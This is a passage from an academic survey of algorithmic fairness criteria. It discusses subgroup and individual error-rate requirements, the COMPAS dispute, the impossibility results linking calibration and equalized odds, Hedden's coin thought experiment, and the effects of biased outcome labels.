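Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee cannot decide between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. They have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee still cannot decide. If indecision means that two applicants are equally far from an ideal applicant, Bridget is as far from the ideal as Claire was with 1300 and as Claire is with 1320. But the higher score moves Claire closer to the ideal, and no set of distances can satisfy all three conditions.

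The last objection is weaker than it looks when the differences are small. A committee could choose a slightly arbitrary distance for Bridget with little effect, because the requirement only limits the gap between applicants' chances. The objection is harder to dismiss if the committee cannot tell whether charity work and a science prize make two applicants close or far apart. Fleisher considers replacing the distances with an incomplete ranking, but notes that this would constrain decisions less.

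The best reply, which Fleisher raises and calls promising, is that the measure is a useful way to collect moral judgments. Once people have decided which differences matter, they can use the measure to apply those decisions to every pair of applicants and help identify unfair treatment. This reply gives up the claim that similar treatment defines fairness, and it works only where a coherent measure exists. But the requirement would still be useful to someone like the poorer college applicant, who could use a published measure to show that the gap in chances was larger than the measure allowed. Fleisher accepts that a clear violation is evidence of unfairness and recommends using individual and group requirements together.

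### Equal error rates across very many subgroups

Another approach keeps the error rates of equalized odds but applies them to far more groups. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns and colleagues propose this as a middle ground that needs neither a measure of similarity nor a formula for true quality. For false positives, every subgroup g in a large collection must satisfy

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ,

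where α(g) is the share of the whole population who belong to g and are unqualified, β(g) is the difference between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate, and γ is the amount of unfairness the decision maker will tolerate. They define a version for acceptance rates in the same way, and the approach also works for false negatives.

Multiplying by α(g) gives small subgroups less protection. If γ is 0.01, a subgroup whose unqualified members make up 10% of the population may have a false positive rate up to ten percentage points from the overall rate. If they make up only 1%, the subgroup may have any false positive rate. Some allowance is unavoidable, because a small subgroup's error rate can be estimated only roughly from a small sample.

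The number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no attribute, but the amount of data required grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, so the main obstacle is computation. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a known problem in machine learning. This means finding a rule from a given class that predicts better than a coin toss, whenever the class contains one that does so by some margin. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to fit the data perfectly.

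Suppose a court flags half of all harmless defendants, including 80% of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of harmless defendants and 42.5% of the rest. An auditor can then use protected attributes alone to predict the court's decisions, by guessing "flagged" for the subgroup and "not flagged" for everyone else. The guess is right for 80% of the subgroup and 57.5% of the others, or 62% overall, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Conversely, any rule that uses protected attributes to predict the court's decisions better than a coin toss divides harmless defendants into two sets that the court flags at different rates. Finding such a subgroup therefore gives the auditor a prediction rule, and vice versa.

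Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for simple classes of rules such as combinations of attributes ("Black and female and over 60") or linear threshold rules, which add up weighted attributes and check whether the total exceeds a cutoff. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can audit every possible population for such subgroups in a reasonable time. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026), which studies linear threshold rules, describes much progress on auditing collections of subgroups small enough to check one by one, but calls the auditing of very large collections stagnant.

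Auditing can still work in practice despite the worst-case results, because ordinary learning methods often succeed on problems that are hard in theory. Kearns and colleagues use such methods in a game between a learner, which minimizes prediction error, and an auditor. In each round, the auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation. If that violation exceeds γ, the learner adds a penalty for the subgroup and trains again. The final rule picks at random among the models from all rounds.

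They tested this on the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 American communities using 122 features. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, so always predicting "low crime" would be wrong about 30% of the time. They treated 18 features as protected, including the racial make-up of the population and of the police, and incomes by race. The subgroups were all those that a linear threshold rule on these features could define.

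Most runs had settled down after about 8,000 rounds. The results ranged from an error of about 21% with no unfairness that the auditor could find to an error of about 12% with an unfairness of 0.025, with many compromises in between. An unfairness of 0.025 could mean that low-crime communities in one subgroup made up a quarter of all communities and had a false positive rate ten percentage points from the overall rate. Removing the detectable unfairness added about nine percentage points to the error, but the predictions were still much better than always guessing "low crime".

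The experiment shows that the method can work on real data with very many subgroups. But the auditor used a heuristic that could have missed some violations, and Kearns and colleagues measured the results on the same data they used for training. Each "individual" in the data was a whole community. The guarantee to a person is still an average over a subgroup, and it protects only against patterns in the attributes the auditor examines. If the subgroups are defined by race and sex, for example, it doesn't protect someone whom a lender rejects because of where they live.

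Searching many subgroups also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,000 fairly treated subgroups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test, about 50 will look unfair by chance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) presents a statistical procedure that, with enough data, limits the expected proportion of wrongly flagged subgroups. Researchers have also extended subgroup comparisons from decisions to explanations, since a model can give people the same decision for different reasons. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a new measure that compares a model's explanations across combinations of protected attributes.

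### Equal error rates over many decisions

In *Average Individual Fairness*, Kearns and colleagues return to single individuals but average each person's errors over many decisions. A student in New York may apply to many public schools through one central system, and an internet user sees a large number of targeted advertisements. Even if every decision is a plain yes or no, such a person has an error rate of their own:

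E(x) = the average, over decision tasks, of the probability that the decision about x is wrong.

A decision maker satisfies the requirement, with tolerances α and β, if there is some common rate γ such that

Pr(|E(x) − γ| > α) ≤ β,

where the probability is over people drawn from the population. If γ is 10%, α is two percentage points and β is 5%, then at least 95% of people have error rates between 8% and 12%. Over 50 decisions, each of them can expect between four and six mistakes.

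Unlike the merit rule, this requirement needs no assumption about how features relate to outcomes. Tossing a coin for every decision gives everyone an error rate of 50%, so a solution always exists, and more accurate ones often do too. The algorithm is again a game between a learner and an auditor. The auditor gives more weight to people with too many errors and less to people with too few, and the learner uses the same weights to train a classifier for each task. The learner then reuses these weights for new tasks.

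Kearns and colleagues prove that the results carry over to new people and new tasks. With enough of both in the training data, the method very probably satisfies the requirement with tolerances of 6α and 2β, and its overall error is close to the lowest possible under the original requirement. The number of people has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks, but the number of tasks only with the logarithm of the number of people, so both conditions can be met at once. But the amounts are very large. The bound on the number of tasks includes the factor 1/(ν⁴α⁴), where ν controls how close the algorithm comes to the best solution. If ν and α are both 0.05, this factor alone is about 26 billion.

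The experiment used far less data. Kearns and colleagues treated 200 neighborhoods from the Communities and Crime data as individuals, turned 50 of the variables into yes-or-no prediction tasks, and used another 20 as features. They ran the algorithm for 1,000 rounds at various tolerances for differences in individual error rates. A loose tolerance gave the lowest average error but the most variation in individual error rates. Tightening it brought the individual rates much closer together and raised the average error. The method did considerably better than a simple alternative that evens out error rates by mixing an accurate model with random guesses.

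Kearns and colleagues then tested the trained models on 200 new neighborhoods and 25 new tasks. Error and unfairness were both higher than in training, but the models kept the same order, so the training results could still be used to choose a compromise between error and unfairness. They acknowledge that their theory guarantees nothing useful for so small a sample, but error increased much less than the theory allows.

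People with equal error rates over many decisions may still suffer unequal harm. Suppose two applicants each face 20 decisions, two of them mistaken. One is denied two loans she would have repaid, while the other gets two loans he will default on. Kearns and colleagues provide a separate version of their method for false positives and say that one for false negatives would work similarly, which would deal with this case. But the average also gives every task the same weight, so a mistaken mortgage rejection counts no more than a badly chosen advertisement. The method also requires someone who controls many decisions about the same people, as a school system or an online platform might, so it would not help a bank that decides on a single mortgage for each applicant.

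## The case against equal error rates

Supporters of individual guarantees think that equalized odds requires too little. Other critics object to requiring equal error rates at all, because they think a decision maker can treat everyone properly and still have different error rates in different groups. If they are right, a qualified applicant cannot conclude that someone wronged her just because her group has the lower true positive rate.

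### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's report on COMPAS made the disagreement widely known. ProPublica counted scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as higher risk. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the results for Broward County.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share labeled higher risk among those with no later arrest | 44.9% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
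| Share labeled lower risk among those with a later arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |

COMPAS does not use race as an input. Northpointe, the company that developed it, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Other researchers added that defendants from the two groups with the same score were later arrested at about the same rate.

Both sides' figures were correct. About 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a later arrest. From these base rates and the table, we can calculate that roughly 63% of the Black defendants labeled higher risk had a later arrest, compared with 59% of the white defendants given that label. A judge could therefore rely on the label about equally for both groups, even though Black defendants with no later arrest received it almost twice as often as white defendants with no later arrest.

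### Why the two standards conflict

The positive predictive value is the share of accepted people who are qualified. When the lender has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, 30 of the 34 people it accepts from group A are qualified, compared with 15 of the 22 from group B. The predictive values are 88% and 68%, even though the error rates are equal.

The gap comes from the base rates. Among the people the lender accepts in a group,

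qualified ÷ unqualified = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate).

The last factor is 50% ÷ 10%, or 5, in both groups, so the lender's approval multiplies the odds that someone is qualified by 5. But group A starts with 60 qualified people to 40 unqualified and has 30 to 4 among those approved, while group B starts with 30 to 70 and has 15 to 7.

The lender could raise group B's predictive value to 88% by accepting the same 15 qualified borrowers but only two unqualified people instead of seven. Group B's false positive rate would then be about 3%, compared with 10% in group A, which would violate equalized odds.

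Chouldechova proved in 2017 that this conflict is general. As *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* summarizes the result, no rule can have equal false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values across groups unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The formula shows that a rule with no false positives is another exception. If the lender accepted half of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, all three measures would be equal across the groups. But among the people it rejected, 30 of 70 would be qualified in group A and 15 of 85 in group B.

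Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in 2016. Scores are calibrated within groups if, in every group, the share of people with a given score who turn out to be qualified equals that score. For example, 70% of the people in each group who score 70% repay their loans. They showed that calibrated scores cannot have both the same average for qualified people in every group and the same average for unqualified people in every group, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

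A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, s₁ the average score of its qualified members and s₀ the average score of its unqualified members. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score must equal its base rate:

p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀, or p × (1 − s₁) = (1 − p) × s₀.

If s₁ and s₀ are the same in every group, only one value of p can solve this equation, so every group must have the same base rate. The exception is perfect prediction, where s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0 and the equation holds for any p.

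Erman, Furendal and Möller, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, call the two conditions that produce the conflict "imperfect prediction" and "base rate inequality". Most real decisions meet both. Defrance and De Bie, in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, instead look for the largest sets of common fairness criteria that a yes-or-no rule can satisfy together.

The proofs leave open which standard a lender should give up. ProPublica concluded that scores like COMPAS are "simultaneously fair and unfair", so someone always has a legitimate complaint. Hedden and Long argue instead that unequal error rates are not grounds for a complaint about fairness.

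### Coins in two rooms

Hedden imagines that each person is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins have different chances of landing heads, and each is labeled with its exact chance. A predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. No other method could be expected to do better. The table shows what happens if the coins land heads exactly as often as expected from their labels.

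| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of heads | 12 coins at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 coins at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads people correctly predicted | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Tails people wrongly predicted to be heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct predictions of heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The base rates are equal, so the impossibility results do not apply, but the predictor still violates both halves of equalized odds. It also violates the version for average scores, since people whose coins land heads receive an average score of about 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B. The positive predictive values also differ between the rooms. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, only calibration within groups holds.

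Suppose a prediction of heads wins a prize, and the people whose coins land heads deserve it. Four deserving people miss out in room B and only one in room A. But each of these five people had a coin that favored tails, and would have missed out with the same coin in the other room. Hedden concludes that the predictor is perfectly fair and that equal error rates are therefore not necessary for fairness. Grant's revised criterion, which uses chances instead of results, avoids this conclusion.

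Hedden extends the argument to real behavior, such as repaying loans. If we randomly assign people to two rooms, any predictor whose scores match their actual probabilities may have different error rates in the two rooms, but it does not treat anyone worse because of their room. This is true even if an unfair society shaped the features the predictor uses.

### How the spread of risk affects error rates

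The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there all land heads close to 50% of the time. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. They argue that legal and economic ideas of fairness mostly concern the margin, meaning whether a decision maker holds everyone to the same cutoff, but error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below it. This is why the lender's true positive rates for groups C and D were so different.

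Long writes that when a decision maker uses calibrated scores and one cutoff, the group with the higher base rate will have the higher false positive rate. This is common but not inevitable. If all 100 people in a group have a 70% chance of repaying a loan and the lender's cutoff is 80%, the lender accepts none of them, so the group's false positive rate is zero. Group C has a lower base rate, 50%, but a higher false positive rate, 10%.

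Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in an expanded version of their work. They used a survey of about 15,000 American adults to estimate diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans had diabetes. If doctors tested everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would test 79% of the Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of the White Americans without it.

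A healthy Asian American is therefore more likely to have an unnecessary blood test. But every patient gets the test when the available evidence suggests it is worth having, and a White patient with the same risk would get it too, so it is hard to see what the healthy patient could complain about. To equalize the two rates, doctors would have to use a cutoff other than 1.5% for at least one group.

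Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every combination of risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each person has equal false positive rates across groups. "Almost every" is used in its technical sense, so exceptions exist, but an arbitrarily small change in either group's distribution can make the rates unequal. The theorem assumes that the costs and benefits of each decision are the same for everyone, so it does not cover a court that has reason to consider jail more harmful for one group.

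Hardt and colleagues hoped that equalized odds would push decision makers to collect better data on groups they predict poorly. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a high false positive rate is an unreliable sign of poor data. They trained a model to predict arrests for violent crime in Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had such an arrest. Its predictions were about equally informative for both groups. Given one random defendant who would have such an arrest and one who would not, the model ranked the first as riskier 76% of the time when both were Black and 75% when both were white, where guessing would give 50%. The false positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants.

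Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by combining low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the same average score. This lowered the group's false positive rate, but the rate matched that of white defendants only when the ranking figure had fallen to 57%, barely better than guessing. An auditor comparing false positive rates would see an improvement, but a harmless Black defendant whom the court still detained would have a stronger complaint than before, because the court had thrown away information that could have helped him.

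A group's false positive rate can also fall while its members suffer more. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that police start arresting many Black people for minor drug offenses and that courts release them before trial because they pose little risk of violence. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a court jails 42 of group B's 70 harmless defendants. If police arrest another 70 harmless members of the group and the court releases them all, the false positive rate drops from 60% to 30%, even though the same 42 people are in jail and the other 70 have been through an arrest.

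### The student with the wrong grade

Long asks whether a person in the group with the higher error rate has a complaint. His example is a teacher who gives papers an A or a B. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher's Bs are correct 80% of the time in both sections. She gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them by mistake, and 20 in section 2, four of them by mistake. So 10% of the papers that deserve an A in section 1 get a B (2 of 20), compared with 40% in section 2 (4 of 10).

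Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He says the grading was unfair to his section because he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long agrees that Filbert can complain about the mistake, but denies that he has any reason to wish he had been in section 1, where the teacher would have graded his paper in the same way. The argument runs as follows:

- A higher false positive rate does not by itself give people a reason to prefer belonging to the other group.
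- If a difference between groups gives people no such reason, they cannot complain that the difference makes the procedure unfair to them.
- If nobody has such a complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

In a variation, the teacher grades section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs there, three of them by mistake. Filbert should now prefer section 2, even though its error rate is still higher (40% versus 15%).

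The example is not fully calibrated, because 18 of the 20 As in section 1 are correct but only 6 of the 10 in section 2. Correcting this would not help Filbert. For As to be 90% reliable in both sections, the teacher would have to give about 24 Bs in section 2, about five of them by mistake, which would widen the gap in error rates.

A more serious difficulty is that Long puts Filbert's risk at 20% in either section, but this is the chance that a paper with a B deserved an A. Filbert wants to know the chance that a paper deserving an A gets a B. If the teacher reads every paper in the same way, that chance can differ between the sections only because a larger share of section 2's A-quality papers look like B papers. Filbert's own paper would look the same in either section, so Long is right that his risk is the same in both.

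The argument is weaker when group membership makes qualified people look unqualified, as it did for the women whose credit files were thin because their families' loans were in their husbands' names. A reliable borrower among them has reason to wish she had belonged to the other group, because her reliability would then be on record. Long could reply that her complaint is about the missing records and would be just as strong if the error rates happened to match. That seems correct, but the low acceptance rate among reliable women may be what reveals the missing records.

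Long also explains why equal error rates seem fair to many people. Suppose a caving trip is unsafe for anyone over six feet tall. The organizers know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough, but they have only 120 places. A fair lottery would give each of the 150 people a 20% chance of exclusion, so the expected exclusion rate would be the same for men and women. If the organizers instead had to guess people's heights from their stride length, they couldn't hold this lottery, because they wouldn't know who was short enough. A lender can't hold a lottery among qualified applicants for the same reason.

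In another of Long's cases, equalizing false positive rates hurts the group it would usually help. A city gives cash to defendants with a high risk of rearrest, and Black defendants have the higher false positive rate. To equalize the rates, the city would have to raise the cutoff for Black defendants, so it would refuse some of them while paying white defendants with the same risk. Long still thinks the rates can matter indirectly. When courts jail a large share of a community's harmless members, each further mistake may do more damage there, which could justify a higher cutoff for jailing people from that community.

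### Whether people are like coins

Hedden concedes that the rooms differ from races or sexes. Nobody has oppressed people because of their room, and the room does not affect which coin a person gets. Real groups with equal base rates probably also have similar spreads of risk, unlike the two rooms. But one case of a fair predictor with unequal error rates is enough to show that fairness does not require equal error rates.

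The natural reply for defenders of equalized odds is to limit the requirement to certain groups or certain predictions. Loi and colleagues limit it to socially salient groups, and the rooms are not such groups. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness requirements. The label on a coin describes that coin, but a lender estimates an applicant's chance of repaying from how other people behaved.

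Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, are sympathetic to a related objection. Hedden's predictor has access to the objective chances, whereas nobody knows the objective chance that a defendant will reoffend, if there is such a thing. They suggest that this makes the coin case different in kind from the problems equalized odds is meant for. They also cite Søgaard and colleagues, who argue that the coin case is not a standard machine learning problem because one cannot test the predictor on a new random sample.

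These replies show that the coin case does not settle what fairness requires of lenders, but they do not show that fairness requires equal error rates. In the coin case, nobody could have predicted better for the four unlucky people in room B. A lender often could have predicted better for a qualified applicant by collecting more records or using the ones it had. If it failed to do so for one group, a qualified member of that group has a complaint that nobody in room B has. If it did everything it reasonably could for both groups, her position is much closer to that of the people in room B, and a defender of equal error rates still has to explain how the lender wronged her.

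### What calibration can and cannot promise

Hedden thinks that calibration is probably necessary for fairness. If borrowers with a score of 70% repay at different rates in different groups, the same score is different evidence depending on the borrower's group. Long imagines that a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but a 60% chance for Black defendants. A court that detains everyone with an 8 then holds Black defendants to a stricter standard, because it detains them at a level of risk at which white defendants go free. A harmless Black defendant who is detained can point to equally risky white defendants whom the court released.

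But calibration can also require a predictor to use group membership. Hedden imagines people in two rooms with unlabeled coins. Every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads, and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. Calibrated scores would have to match these percentages, so people would get different scores solely because of their rooms. Hedden leans toward accepting this and giving up the idea that fairness requires ignoring group membership.

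Calibration alone also gives a qualified person little protection. The lender that could not tell good risks from bad ones in a poor neighborhood rejected all the good risks, even though its scores were calibrated. A lender could also do this on purpose. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that ignores individual records and scores people only by zip code to turn away Black applicants, and they compare this to redlining. The qualified applicants have an obvious complaint, which would show up in a comparison of true positive rates but not in a check of calibration.

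Lippert-Rasmussen, who denies that calibration is necessary, is accordingly open in principle to adjusting a finished algorithm to counteract unequal false positive rates.

The philosopher Lily Hu challenges the argument for calibration in *Does Calibration Mean What They Say It Means* (2025). Everyone belongs to many groups, and scores that are calibrated for some of them may not be for others. COMPAS scores, for example, are roughly calibrated by race, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffend, compared with about 65% of men. Calibration by race therefore does not establish how likely a particular Black woman with a score of seven is to reoffend. On Hu's view, the woman's score would have the meaning that calibration is supposed to give it only if it were calibrated in every group she belongs to, and only a perfect predictor could achieve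 that for everyone.

A mathematical proof supports Hu on this last point. Nielsen and Stewart cite the proof, which shows that scores are calibrated for every possible group only if they are perfect. A single person can count as a group, and that group's base rate is either 0% or 100%, so the person's score must match it. Defenders of calibration can reply that only some groups matter, but they must then explain why those groups determine what an individual's score means. The objection doesn't help equalized odds, because error rates can also be equal across one set of groups and unequal across another.

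### Attempts at reconciliation

Some philosophers have tried to keep something of both equalized odds and equal predictive value. Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, modifies both requirements by using matching, a method from research on cause and effect that compares members of different groups who are alike in other relevant ways, instead of comparing whole groups. Beigang argues that the modified requirements no longer conflict.

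Suppose we match the lender's applicants in groups C and D by their chance of repaying. Each group has 50 people with a 90% chance, and the lender accepts all of them, so it treats the matched people identically. The people in group C with a 10% chance and those in group D with a 70% chance have no counterparts in the other group, so we leave them out of the comparison. In the coin case, the rooms have no kind of coin in common, so there is nobody to compare.

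Matching therefore removes differences that come only from the spread of risk. The result depends on which traits we use to decide that people are alike, and similarity measures had the same difficulty. If we matched applicants on the thickness of their credit files, we would compare reliable women with thin files to men with thin files, and the women's disadvantage would disappear from the comparison. The matched comparison also leaves out the 35 people in group D whom the lender rejected but who would have repaid, so any argument on their behalf would need a different basis.

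Nielsen and Stewart keep equalized odds and replace calibration with a weaker requirement they call Spanning. Spanning requires a group's base rate to lie between the group's lowest and highest scores. A lender would violate it if 25% of a group repaid but the lender scored every member's chance of repaying above 25%. The scores would be too high for the group as a whole, regardless of how any other group was scored.

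They show that scores can satisfy both Spanning and equalized odds when base rates differ. In their simplest example, one of three people is qualified in the first group and two of three in the second. In both groups, every qualified person scores 2/3 and every unqualified person scores 1/3, so the scores satisfy equalized odds. Both groups' base rates also lie within the range of scores. The scores are not calibrated, because everyone who scores 2/3 is qualified.

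Nielsen and Stewart acknowledge that Spanning is weak on its own and do not claim that the two requirements together guarantee fairness. If a yes scores 1 and a no scores 0, a lender satisfies Spanning whenever it accepts at least one person and rejects at least one in each group. The lender that accepts half of group B's qualified applicants by taking all the men and none of the women therefore satisfies both requirements.

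## Who counts as qualified

Some of the disagreement over equal error rates comes from the word "qualified", which can mean three things. A loan applicant may be qualified because she would in fact repay (Y = 1), because she is likely to repay given the evidence available today, or because she morally deserves the loan. The same person can be qualified in one sense and unqualified in another.

### Two applicants with the same chance

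Suppose Ruth and Omar apply for loans. They have handled money equally well, and based on everything the lender could find out, each has a 70% chance of repaying. Ruth would repay, but Omar would default because his employer is going to close without warning. The lender accepts only people with at least an 80% chance, so it rejects both.

Equalized odds counts Ruth as qualified and Omar as unqualified, so rejecting Ruth lowers her group's true positive rate, while rejecting Omar counts as a correct decision. A rule based on chances has to treat them alike. A rule based on what people deserve also has to treat them alike if the closure of a company doesn't affect what Omar deserves.

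The law sometimes judges people by the risk they take, as when it punishes drunk drivers even if they cause no accident. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, defend this on the ground that the difference between drivers who crash and those who don't is mostly luck. By the same reasoning, Ruth has no better claim to a loan than Omar. In a criminal trial, however, an innocent defendant has a claim to acquittal that a guilty one lacks, even if the evidence against them is identical. But guilt is a fact by the time of the trial, whereas Omar's default depends on later events. The comparison therefore supports Grant's proposal to count only qualifications that are settled when the decision is made.

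| Meaning of "qualified" | Ruth and Omar | Arguments that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | Only Ruth is qualified | Hardt and colleagues' definition of equalized odds |
| Has a good chance of repaying | Equally qualified | Hedden's coin case, Long's defense of a single cutoff, Joseph and colleagues' merit rule |
| Deserves the loan | Depends on what creates a claim to it | Loi and colleagues' fair chances, Dwork and colleagues' measure of similarity |

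The last row fits Dwork and colleagues only loosely, because their measure of similarity could use any of the three meanings.

### Two scenarios with identical numbers

Even people who agree to judge a lender by outcomes may be unable to tell from the numbers whether a score is unfair to anyone. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two invented scenarios. In both, the protected attribute A is 1 for half of the applicants and −1 for the other half. Y is 1 for applicants who would repay and −1 for those who would not. Using −1 instead of 0 simplifies the formulas.

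In Scenario I, repayment depends on the group:

Pr(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ay)).

About 88% of people in the group with A = 1 would repay, compared with 12% in the other group. The lender sees two features. X₁ equals A and could be the language an applicant speaks at home. X₂ could be the applicant's financial activity, and it is related to the group only through repayment. It is given by X₂ = Y + noise, with normally distributed noise of mean 0 and variance 1.

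The lender predicts best by combining both features. Based on group membership alone, the odds of repayment are exp(2a). The financial record multiplies them by exp(2x₂), giving exp(2(a + x₂)), so the best score is R* = X₁ + X₂. This score adds a point for members of one group and subtracts a point for members of the other, which looks like profiling. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is R̃ = X₂, which ignores the group.

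In Scenario II, the lender sees a single feature, X₃, which could be income or wealth. The groups differ in income. For people with A = a, X₃ comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is a + 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2a)) and a − 1 otherwise. Repayment depends only on income:

Pr(Y = y | X₃ = x₃) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2yx₃)).

Now the best score is R* = X₃. It doesn't use the group, but it violates equalized odds. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to use R̃ = X₃ − A, which takes a point from everyone in the richer group and gives a point to everyone in the poorer one.

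Within each group, A + X₂ in Scenario I has the same distribution as income in Scenario II, and it predicts repayment by the same formula. So Y, A, R* and R̃ have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, and any test that uses only outcomes, groups and scores must give the same result for both. In both scenarios, R* fails equalized odds but passes a rival test, since people with the same R* repay equally often in each group. Giving the auditor all three features would not help much, because X₃ = X₁ + X₂ is consistent with either scenario. The auditor has to know what the features mean or which ones cause which.

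### What the adjustment does to a person

Suppose the lender accepts everyone with a score above zero. Using R*, it accepts 98% of the qualified people in the group with A = 1 and 50% of those in the other group. Using R̃, it accepts 84% in both. Carla, in the first group, and Dev, in the second, each have an R* of 0.5, which corresponds to a 73% chance of repaying. The adjustment lowers Carla's score to −0.5 and raises Dev's to 1.5, so the lender now rejects her and accepts him.

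In Scenario I, these adjusted scores are their financial records. Dev's record is much better than Carla's, but the difference didn't show in R* because his score was lowered for his group. Carla has little reason to complain that the lender no longer raises her score for the language her family speaks. But someone who judges strictly by chances of repaying would still call the two equally qualified, since group membership is evidence here. Hedden leaned toward accepting this in his case of the unlabeled coins.

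In Scenario II, Carla and Dev have the same income, and the lender rejects her only because of her group. She has a serious complaint if "qualified" refers to her chance of repaying. A defender of equalized odds can answer that without the adjustment, the lender would reject half of the people in Dev's group who would repay, compared with 2% in hers. Hardt and colleagues describe such a shift as a sort of affirmative action. They justify it by noting that the score is more strongly correlated with group membership than repayment is (about 0.83 versus 0.76 in their example). They want the burden of this uncertainty to fall on the decision maker, but in Scenario II part of it also falls on Carla.

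### Wrongly recorded outcomes

Both scenarios assume that the lender knows Y correctly. Suppose instead that clerks record some people in group B as defaulters for late payments they would have forgiven in group A. Assume for now that the lender can look up a recorded outcome for every applicant, including those it rejected. Of group B's 100 applicants, 50 are qualified, but the records list only 30 of them as qualified. The lender treats the other 20 like everyone else recorded as unqualified, and accepts two of the 20.

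| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as qualified, accepted | 30 of 60 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Recorded as unqualified, accepted | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Truly qualified, accepted | 30 of 60 (50%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Truly unqualified, accepted | 4 of 40 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

The lender appears to satisfy equalized odds, but a qualified person in group B has a much lower chance of a loan on average than one in group A. An auditor who knew only that the records missed 20 qualified people could still put limits on group B's true positive rate. It would be 30% if the lender had accepted none of the 20. If all seven of the people it accepted from those recorded as unqualified were among the 20, the rate would be 44%, still below group A's. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows more generally that the hidden gap grows with the difference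 in recording errors between groups, and that fitting the faulty records more accurately widens the gap.

Bad records can also make equalized odds exclude a perfect rule. If the lender accepted exactly the people who would repay, it would accept all 60 in group A and all 50 in group B. It would accept none of the applicants recorded as unqualified in group A but 20 of the 70 in group B, so it would seem to violate equalized odds. It would still satisfy equal opportunity, because it would accept everyone recorded as qualified in both groups. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, minimizing errors on such records subject to equal opportunity yields the best rule for the true outcomes, while equalized odds excludes that rule.

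In criminal justice, the question is whether a person committed a new crime, but the recorded outcome is usually a new arrest. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offenses. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests.

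Fogliato and colleagues calculate how many unrecorded crimes it would take to change the conclusions about COMPAS. For simplicity, they assume that nobody is arrested for a crime they didn't commit and that only white defendants have unrecorded crimes. If 12 of every 100 white defendants reoffended without being caught, Black and white defendants would have the same true rate of reoffending. Many of ProPublica's critics blamed the gaps in error rates on unequal base rates, and if they were right, the gaps should then disappear.

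The gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants would not disappear, and under most assumptions about the 12 hidden reoffenders, they would be larger than the ones ProPublica reported. With rounded figures, the formulas of Fogliato and colleagues give a true false positive rate for white defendants between 4% and 29%, depending on how COMPAS had labeled the 12, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The share of white reoffenders labeled lower risk would be between 37% and 61%, compared with 28% for Black reoffenders.

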